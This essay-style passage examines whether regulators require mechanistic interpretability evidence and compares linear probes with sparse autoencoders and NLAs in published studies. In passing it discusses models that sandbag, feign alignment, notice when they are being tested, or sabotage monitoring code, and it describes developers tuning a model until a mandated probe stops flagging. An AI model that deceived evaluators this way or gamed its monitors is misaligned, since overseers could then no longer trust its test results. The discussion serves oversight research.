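The AI Act obliges the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to a small number of companies. The experts who led the drafting assumed 5 to 15, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

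The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) does not contain the word "interpretability". Its examples of evaluation methods include question sets, red-teaming and simulations, but no methods that examine a model's activations. For each relevant evaluation, a company has to give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. After a serious incident, it has to analyse the root cause by describing the harmful outputs and what contributed to them, including the inputs. The company could include evidence from the model's internals in that analysis, but would not have to.

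The drafters knew about white-box methods. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the working groups, had introduced linear probes with Guillaume Alain in 2016. The chapter allows for white-box methods in two places.

First, under the code, evaluators, including independent ones, should get "as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits" and other technical details. This is probably the closest any of these texts comes to requiring something interpretability needs. But a developer could argue that activations are not appropriate for a particular test, and the code also tells developers to consider the security risks of deeper access. A separate provision, on outside evaluators who study a model after release, mentions chains of thought but not activations.

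The second is a standard that changes as research advances. Evaluations have to be "at least state-of-the-art" and minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for instance by sandbagging. Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice. If white-box methods became the best way to detect sandbagging, signatories would arguably have to use them without any change to the code. For now, the code's wording favours fine-tuning, which it names as a way to bring out a model's full abilities. UK AISI's blue team also found fine-tuning more effective than its probes.

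American state laws require less. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, California's SB 53 sets transparency requirements for developers' safety frameworks and for incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties. Neither law requires developers to examine activations. However, California requires developers to report when a model deceives them to get around controls, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The law doesn't specify how developers should determine whether a model meant to deceive anyone, but Anthropic used an NLA to investigate this kind of question in Claude Mythos Preview.

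Bank supervisors have asked for explanations for longer than AI regulators have. US guidance from 2011 told banks to have independent staff challenge each model, check that its design was sound and compare its predictions with what happened. Where a supplier kept a model's workings secret, the bank was to rely more on benchmarks and on varying the inputs, both black-box methods. The Bank of England's 2023 principles mention interpretability as something a bank can consider when judging a model's complexity. These rules would not require a bank to build a monitor like the one two Barclays analysts designed, though a supervisor might well like it.

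### Reasons for a decision and mechanisms behind it

Companies can usually meet a legal right to an explanation without mechanistic interpretability, because such rights concern the reasons for a decision rather than how the network works. Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person seriously affected by certain high-risk systems can ask for an explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The EU's data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

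In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in Austria, where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court said the customer should get an understandable account of how the check had used their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result.

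A bank can produce that kind of explanation from a model's inputs and outputs alone. Suppose its neural network refuses a loan to someone whose debts equal 45% of their income. The bank reruns the model with smaller debts and finds that it would approve the loan at 35%. The applicant now knows what to change, though neither they nor the bank knows how the network reached its decision.

A mechanistic researcher who studied the activations might find that the network also infers the applicant's ethnicity from their address, which the applicant would want to know. Rerunning the model with smaller debts would not reveal this, although the bank could also discover it by varying the address. Even a complete map of the network would not show whether a member of staff had reviewed the refusal, which Article 86 also covers.

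US credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they turn someone down. Black-box tools such as SHAP and LIME can already suggest reasons for an opaque model's decision, although Amodei used mortgages as an example of a market that such models cannot enter. For lenders to adopt mechanistic methods, the methods would have to give more accurate reasons, and lenders would have to care about the added accuracy.

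### Whether a regulator has acted on a mechanistic finding

There is no known example of a regulator acting on a mechanistic finding. None of the laws, codes and official reports above records one. The search did not cover enforcement decisions, court files or supervisors' letters to companies, many of which are confidential, so a case could exist.

EU regulators have also had little time to provide an example of using interpretability research. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Before that date, it could not demand information, get access to a model or order a recall.

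The AI Office may have received some mechanistic findings. Signatories have to report "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", and the steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 seem to qualify. If Anthropic reported such results, officials may have considered them without saying so.

Officials would also need the expertise to judge them. The code's chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and cited UK AISI as an example of how to recruit. They noted, however, that UK AISI "does not even have regulation to enforce". It can share its findings with a developer but cannot order the developer to act on them.

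### Should the law demand this evidence?

Supporters of a legal duty can argue that outside evaluators currently get only the access developers agree to give them. Apollo Research has asked for much more. A law could set the terms of access for every large developer, including those that have not signed the EU's code. If DARPA is right that companies neglect some of this research because it does not pay off soon, a legal requirement would also give them a reason to invest in it.

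In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey published in November 2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues argue that standard behavioural safeguards are not robust to sophisticated failures, such as a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims. They also argue that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a regulator who looks only at test results could approve a model that behaves worse in use.

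But the survey also says it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for dealing with such failures. This uncertainty is a strong reason not to write a particular method into law. A legislator who asked for the most promising tool in 2024 would probably have been told about SAEs. Within about a year, Google DeepMind had made SAE research a lower priority, and in 2026 Anthropic was auditing models with NLAs. If a law had required SAEs, companies might still be training them to comply, without anyone reading the results.

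A compulsory test could also make officials too confident, because most of them could not tell a true NLA description from a false one. Developers would know which test they had to pass, and one under commercial pressure might keep adjusting its model until the required probe stopped flagging problems. By Goodhart's law, the probe would then be a less reliable measure, but the model would still have the regulator's approval.

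Even Amodei, who has done more than most to promote interpretability, opposed a mandate in his 2025 essay because he thought it was not yet clear what such a law should require. He preferred to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. The proposal is sensible, though it would suit Anthropic, which already publishes more of this work than its competitors. If companies had to disclose failures as well as successes, outsiders would learn how often these tools fail to produce anything useful to developers.

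Rules on access and disclosure are therefore easier to justify than rules that prescribe a method. They would let evaluators try white-box tools and let others see the results, whether or not the tools turn out to work. The EU's moving standard could then make a method compulsory once it became the best available. Somebody would still have to decide when that had happened, and an official relying on *AuditBench* today would choose a black-box tool.

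## Why some results spread and others stay inside

Engineers face the same choice between a white-box tool and something simpler. Of the white-box tools, linear probes have so far spread the furthest. They are old and simple, and they run in Gemini and in OpenAI's internal monitoring. Researchers are the main users of SAEs, although the field put far more effort into them than into probes. Hardly anyone uses attribution graphs outside the companies that make them.

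The simplest explanation is that probes work better than sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Several groups compared SAEs with simpler methods in 2025, and at least two of them had hoped that SAEs would perform better.

### SAEs against simpler methods

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the results that led their team to cut back its work on SAEs. They had wanted a task they could describe without mentioning interpretability, and chose detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model.

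The researchers trained detectors on 4,046 prompts. Some were harmful requests with a jailbreak attached, and others were harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were absent from the training prompts. The researchers thought sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might do better on this test. A linear probe can use every number in an activation, including numbers that reflect accidental differences between the two groups of training prompts. A detector built from a few readable SAE features should be less able to rely on those differences.

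The linear probe did better instead. It scored 0.999 on the final test, where 1 means it always ranks a harmful prompt above a harmless one. No single SAE feature could fit even the training prompts. Combinations of about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

Another experiment points to part of the cause. The researchers trained linear probes on the SAE's rebuilt activations instead of the originals. The score fell by only 0.002 on prompts like those in training, but by 0.048 on the new ones. The SAE had evidently discarded information that the probe needed, so choosing its features more cleverly would probably not have been enough.

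One task could have been a bad choice for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried 113 datasets, with questions such as whether a headline had made the front page or whether a tweet was happy. They simulated an engineer who picks whichever of five ordinary methods does best on one set of examples and then applies it to another. They then added SAE probes to the options and checked whether results on the second set improved.

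Giving an engineer the option of using SAE probes can lower the final score. Suppose an ordinary probe scores 0.90 on both the validation and test sets, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation and 0.87 on test. An engineer who chooses by validation score picks the SAE probe and loses 0.03 on the test set. With plenty of balanced training data, the imagined engineer picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average result fell slightly.

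Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one of the two answers as rare as 5%, and mislabelled up to half the examples. None of this gave SAEs a meaningful advantage on average. On eight datasets where the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for instance in language, SAE probes often did worse than an ordinary linear probe. In one of these datasets, the task was to spot the phrase "living room". The eight SAE features that best separated its training prompts included one for objects used in scientific experiments. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

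*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) added steering to the comparison. Its 500 concepts came from the published labels of SAE features for Gemma models, so each concept supposedly had a matching feature. The benchmark measured how well each method detected a concept in a text and how well the method made Gemma work the concept into an answer. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

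| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature picked with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Choosing features with training examples instead of by their labels raised the SAEs' detection score to 0.917, which closed most of the gap. Wu and colleagues accept that the labels, written by a language model, partly explain the SAEs' poor results. But counting words scores about as well in detection, and the better-chosen features did not steer any better.

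Prompting also improved far more with model size. Its steering score rose from about 0.71 on the two-billion-parameter Gemma model to 1.07 on the nine-billion-parameter one, while the score for SAEs stayed at about 0.16. Leading models follow instructions much better than either Gemma model, so their developers have little reason to steer them towards a topic when a prompt will do. Steering makes more sense where asking would defeat the purpose, as when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested.

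OpenAI's comparison was kinder to SAEs. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, used a version of GPT-4o and an SAE with about half a million features. They tried to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews in four ways:

- **Asking.** They asked the model whether a passage contained violence, for example, and compared its scores for "Yes" and "No".
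- **An ordinary probe.** This read the activation at the last token of the passage.
- **A prompted probe.** They added the question to the passage and then probed the last token, where the model was about to answer.
- **An SAE probe.** For each feature, they took its greatest strength anywhere in the passage, and they trained a classifier on the 1,000 most useful features.

With enough training data, all three probes could do better than asking a model. The prompted probe needed the fewest examples, but it requires running the model again. Tillman and Mossing found that the SAE probe was better than the ordinary one for developers who cannot do that. But the SAE probe transferred less well. In two of four tests with a different language or format, it did worse than an ordinary probe that had matched it on familiar text.

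Much of the SAE's advantage may come from using tokens from the whole passage. A threat can take up one sentence of a long conversation, and the last token may hardly reflect it. Taking the maximum of each raw activation across tokens did not help in the OpenAI study, but tokens can be combined in other ways. Smith and colleagues point out that in Kantamneni's study, SAE features pooled across tokens did not consistently beat probes that learn which tokens to attend to. The Gemini probes also combine scores from many tokens, without an SAE.

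Tillman and Mossing also report anecdotally that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence. A company that only wanted to filter abuse could probably use such a model and ignore activations.

In 2024, Anthropic compared SAE features with raw activations on prompts about biological weapons. It found that the features could be competitive but added a lot of complexity, and it suggested using raw activations where accuracy mattered most. The system it tested on real traffic a year later used a linear probe on raw activations.

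Researchers have now tested single neurons in a similar way. A neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its own activity, to the model's activations, so a researcher can use its activity as a detector and the list as a steering direction without any training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons in open-weight models by looking at the passages that activated them and at what they contributed to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. This makes them useful to people without labelled data, though someone who has the data would usually still train a classifier.

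### Known concepts and unknown ones

In each of the detection tests, the researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it, which favours probes. A probe learns from the labels exactly which difference matters and can use any direction in the activations to capture it. An SAE's features are fixed in training, before anyone has chosen what to detect. That training favours features that help rebuild typical activations, whether or not they separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

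Smith and colleagues could not tell why no small set of features captured harmful intent, though the result for a user is the same whatever the reason. The model may have no such concept, since what counts as harmful depends partly on the people who label the data. Or the model may have the concept, but the SAE missed it or split it into pieces. The probe's success on new prompts is some evidence for the second explanation, because a purely arbitrary category should not have transferred so well.

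Someone who does not know what to label can still look through an SAE's features, and some of them may be surprising. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a position paper for ICML 2026, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that the positive results on SAEs come from searching for unknown concepts and the negative ones from working with known concepts. Nanda had drawn much the same lesson from his team's work. He found SAEs "pretty great" at suggesting unexpected explanations, but said they did worse than probes and steering vectors when the researchers already had a concept in mind.

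In an early version of his team's study of harmful requests, one of the best SAE features for telling harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers checked and found that only the harmless prompts included questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final test. This also helped the linear probe, which outperformed the SAE but might otherwise have learned to detect punctuation.

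The distinction explains only some cases of adoption. If it explained them all, people with a fixed target would choose probes, and people with an open question would choose SAEs. Companies that monitor for misuse do use probes, and Prima Mente trained an SAE to find out what its Alzheimer's model had learned after probes had failed to settle the question. But the bioengineers in Qilu used SAE features to sort enzymes into 161 known classes. Alibaba's Qwen team used them to reduce unwanted Chinese text, also a clearly defined target, and got at least slightly better results than with rival methods. The Barclays analysts knowingly gave up some accuracy for features they could show to an auditor.

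Other methods can also be used for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find flaws in datasets, but could find similar flaws with ordinary probes. Smith and colleagues describe how to do this by running a trained probe over a large body of ordinary text and reading the passages that activate it most. If these are full of question marks, the probe has learned the wrong thing. In *AuditBench*, where the investigating agent had to discover an unknown behaviour, black-box tools did better than SAEs. So SAEs seem to do better relative to other methods when the concept is unknown than when it is known, but they are not necessarily the best tool even then.

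### Whether the tests were fair to SAEs

Defenders of SAEs can reply that the tests used poor SAEs, poor labels or the wrong tasks. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the labels were poor. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They looked for SAE features that were active mostly in posts with a particular tag, and kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these features scored far higher than Wu and colleagues had reported for SAE steering. On several forums it came close to the LoRA fine-tuning score from *AxBench*, though it remained behind prompting.

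This is decent evidence that many SAE features, when labelled well, have the effect the label describes, but the comparison with fine-tuning is less fair than it looks. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from *AxBench*, which used different concepts. Prompting did better on their simpler labels than on the old ones, so fine-tuning might have improved too. They also kept only the best matches, but an engineer who wants to steer towards a particular concept cannot swap it for another that has a good feature. They call steering "controlled damage" to the model and expect it to be less useful in products than in research.

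The complaint about tasks is harder to assess. Smith and colleagues accept that a badly chosen task may explain any single failure, and that it is very hard to tell a fixable flaw in SAEs from a fundamental one. They were more worried by how few clear successes anyone had found. In one of the exceptions, a study found that SAEs were better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, which are search patterns that programmers use. Regular expressions are a simple concept that an SAE probably captures easily, and few people need to suppress them.

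I put more weight on the choice of tasks in Kantamneni's study, where the researchers picked conditions they thought would favour SAEs. Their results do not rule out better SAEs, but a practitioner in 2025 had to choose among the ones that existed.

### No access to the weights

Performance cannot be the whole explanation, because many people lack the model access they would need to compare white-box methods with the alternatives. If access were the main obstacle, white-box methods would spread almost only among developers and users of open-weight models, which is roughly what has happened. The protein researchers and the Barclays analysts worked with models they could run themselves, while METR investigated OpenAI's agents from transcripts.

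*AxBench* shows how much access a test can require. Wu and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, could run it because Google had published Gemma's weights and Google DeepMind had published SAEs for the model. They left out the largest version of Gemma, with 27 billion parameters, because nobody had released a list of labels for its SAE features.

But access explains little about which methods spread. Engineers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have the weights, the SAEs and the people who trained them, yet both companies built probes for misuse monitoring. UK AISI's blue team also had good access, but did not trust its probes' results. Opening up more models would probably increase the use of probes and fine-tuning first.

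### Outputs that need an expert reader

A probe returns one number and an NLA returns a paragraph, whereas an attribution graph can have hundreds of nodes. If ease of reading decided what people adopt, numbers and text would spread first and graphs last. NLAs fit this pattern well, since Anthropic used them in a release audit before publishing the method.

The biologists are a partial exception. Several groups used SAE features without help from interpretability researchers, even though the features are not easy to read. They had the relevant expertise, which was knowledge of proteins. A feature that responds to a binding site means more to a biochemist than to someone who trains SAEs. Interpretability may spread more easily to fields where the users know the subject better than the people who build the tools. A bank's compliance officer has no such advantage when deciding whether a feature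 really represents "high risk".

Automatic labels, which are meant to solve this problem, can leave out a neuron's effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, the companion to the study of neurons as detectors, describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the word "John" in two unrelated contexts. One is a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and the other concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description covers only what activates the neuron and does not mention John, so an outsider relying on it would not learn what the neuron adds to the output.

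### No agreed test of an explanation

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review that Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) wrote for the field, divides reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking whether the description is right. Researchers have many methods for the first two steps but agree much less on how to do the third.

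Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) show why some results stay inside the field. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers cannot count how many of them an SAE has found. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead tested SAEs on artificial data built from features they had chosen themselves. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. SAEs may do better on real activations, but nobody can check whether they do.

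In November 2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues were still proposing what a good test would measure. According to the University of Oxford, their survey suggests judging an explanation of a behaviour by how accurately it identifies the processes behind the behaviour, how complete it is, whether its findings are consistent, whether tests can verify them and how easy it is to understand. These criteria are sensible but can conflict, because a complete explanation of a large model is unlikely to be easy to understand.

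If this were what holds the field back, outsiders would mostly adopt results they can verify in some other way. Many of the successes fit this pattern. Engineers can test a probe on labelled prompts without asking what it represents. Anthropic could confirm what the NLA suggested about the Russian answers by finding the faulty examples in the training data. Regulators would often have to take an explanation on trust, and none is known to have acted on one.

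SHAP and other feature attribution methods are a counterexample. They are popular even though many people in the survey by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues did not know how to check an explanation. Being easy to run seems to have been enough for these methods to spread. The lack of a test may therefore matter most to careful users with a lot at stake, such as the blue team deciding whether to report that a model is sandbagging.

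### Evidence from small models

Researchers often study small models because they are cheap and can be inspected freely. Casper thought that such results would not carry over to large models. If so, we would expect people who run large models to ignore these results, and adoption to pick up as researchers study more capable models. Nanda gives some support for this, saying that the work on Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested became possible only because models had recently become capable enough to behave that way.

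Induction heads influenced the design of new architectures even though researchers could study them in small models. The mechanism is so basic that designers could turn it into a test for any language model. By contrast, findings about scheming or suspicion can hardly come from a model that is too weak to scheme.

Model size also affects some methods more than others. In *AxBench*, the gap between prompting and SAEs was wider on a larger model, so studies of small models may overstate how well steering compares with prompting. OpenAI's study of GPT-4o found SAE probes more useful than the Gemma studies had, but it also used different data and combined tokens differently, so the larger model may not be the reason.

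An unrepresentative model can also mislead the whole field. If Cammarata is right about InceptionV1, the old image network he retrained, researchers spent years building SAEs to solve a problem that newer networks mostly do not have, and outsiders who waited to adopt them lost little.

### Rewards for new methods

Researchers build careers on publications, and reviewers like new methods. These incentives would probably lead to many new methods, few comparisons with what practitioners already use, and adoption mainly where an employer pays someone to make a method reliable. Most of the explainability papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues reviewed mainly offered a new method, which fits this expectation. When Kantamneni and colleagues reviewed the evidence on SAEs in early 2025, they knew of only two earlier studies reporting that SAEs did not help on a practical task.

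The negative results appeared either informally or alongside a new method. Smith and colleagues released theirs as informal "snippets" because they did not consider them a good fit for a paper. *AxBench*, a benchmark meant to compare existing methods, also introduced a new one, ReFT-r1, which learns to detect a concept and steer towards it at the same time. ReFT-r1 scored 0.543 for steering, more than three times the SAEs' score. It may well be a good method, but the paper would have been useful without it.

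These incentives explain the shortage of evidence better than they explain what people adopt. The linear probe was nearly ten years old when Google put it into Gemini, and nobody's career depended on its novelty. It spread once a company had a use for it and engineers had worked out how to run it on long prompts. Anthropic, by contrast, was already using NLAs while they were still new. In both cases the people who developed the tool worked at the company that needed it, so they had a reason to make it work that university researchers usually lack.

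### Proposals to make the work actionable

Several groups have proposed ways to make the research more useful outside the field. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network partly as being able to use that knowledge to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve a practical goal such as controlling it. Orgad, Barez and colleagues want insights that change what people do, and comparisons with methods from outside interpretability. Peng, Movva and colleagues suggest using SAEs for questions where nobody knows the relevant concept yet.

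Nanda's team at Google DeepMind chooses projects by asking whether the problem is critical to AI going well, whether interpretability researchers have an advantage in solving it, and whether they can test their ideas on today's models. Nanda counts careful detective work among these advantages, though it may not involve a model's internals. Suppose a model puts a serious security flaw into code that monitors other models. The cause might be sabotage or confusion, and nobody will respond properly until someone can make a rigorous case for one or the other. Investigating such cases would make the researchers more useful, but it would not necessarily spread mechanistic interpretability, because a company could hire them for their judgement and never use a white-box tool.

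Practice has changed, but mostly not because of these proposals. Google DeepMind cut back its SAE research in March 2025 because of its own experiments and similar results elsewhere, eight months before it published its pragmatic vision. In the March post, it reported that linear probes needed little compute and worked surprisingly well, and it expected that developers could use them to monitor leading models. János Kramár, who co-wrote the post, and Joshua Engels, who co-led the study of 113 datasets, are listed first on the later study of probes for Gemini. I think this is the clearest case of a comparison with baselines changing what researchers built.

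Some researchers also moved from SAEs to NLAs. Subhash Kantamneni and Dan Mossing, who had each worked on one of the 2025 comparisons, both co-wrote Anthropic's paper on NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLAs with other tools on an auditing task, which is closer to what Kantamneni had asked for than another measurement of how well a method reconstructs activations.

Lindsey explains the Anthropic team's new priorities mainly by what models have started to do, and does not present them as a response to calls for actionable research. The cybersecurity incidents would probably have led the team to these priorities even if nobody had written a position paper.

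There is less sign of change outside the large companies. Shone and Dunlap compare neurons with keyword search and trained classifiers in their abstract, which is encouraging, but they did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme. The paper by Orgad and colleagues dates only from 2026, and conference papers take months to write and review. A fair test would count how many interpretability papers compared their method with a good prompt or an ordinary classifier before and after the proposals appeared, but nobody seems to have published such a count.
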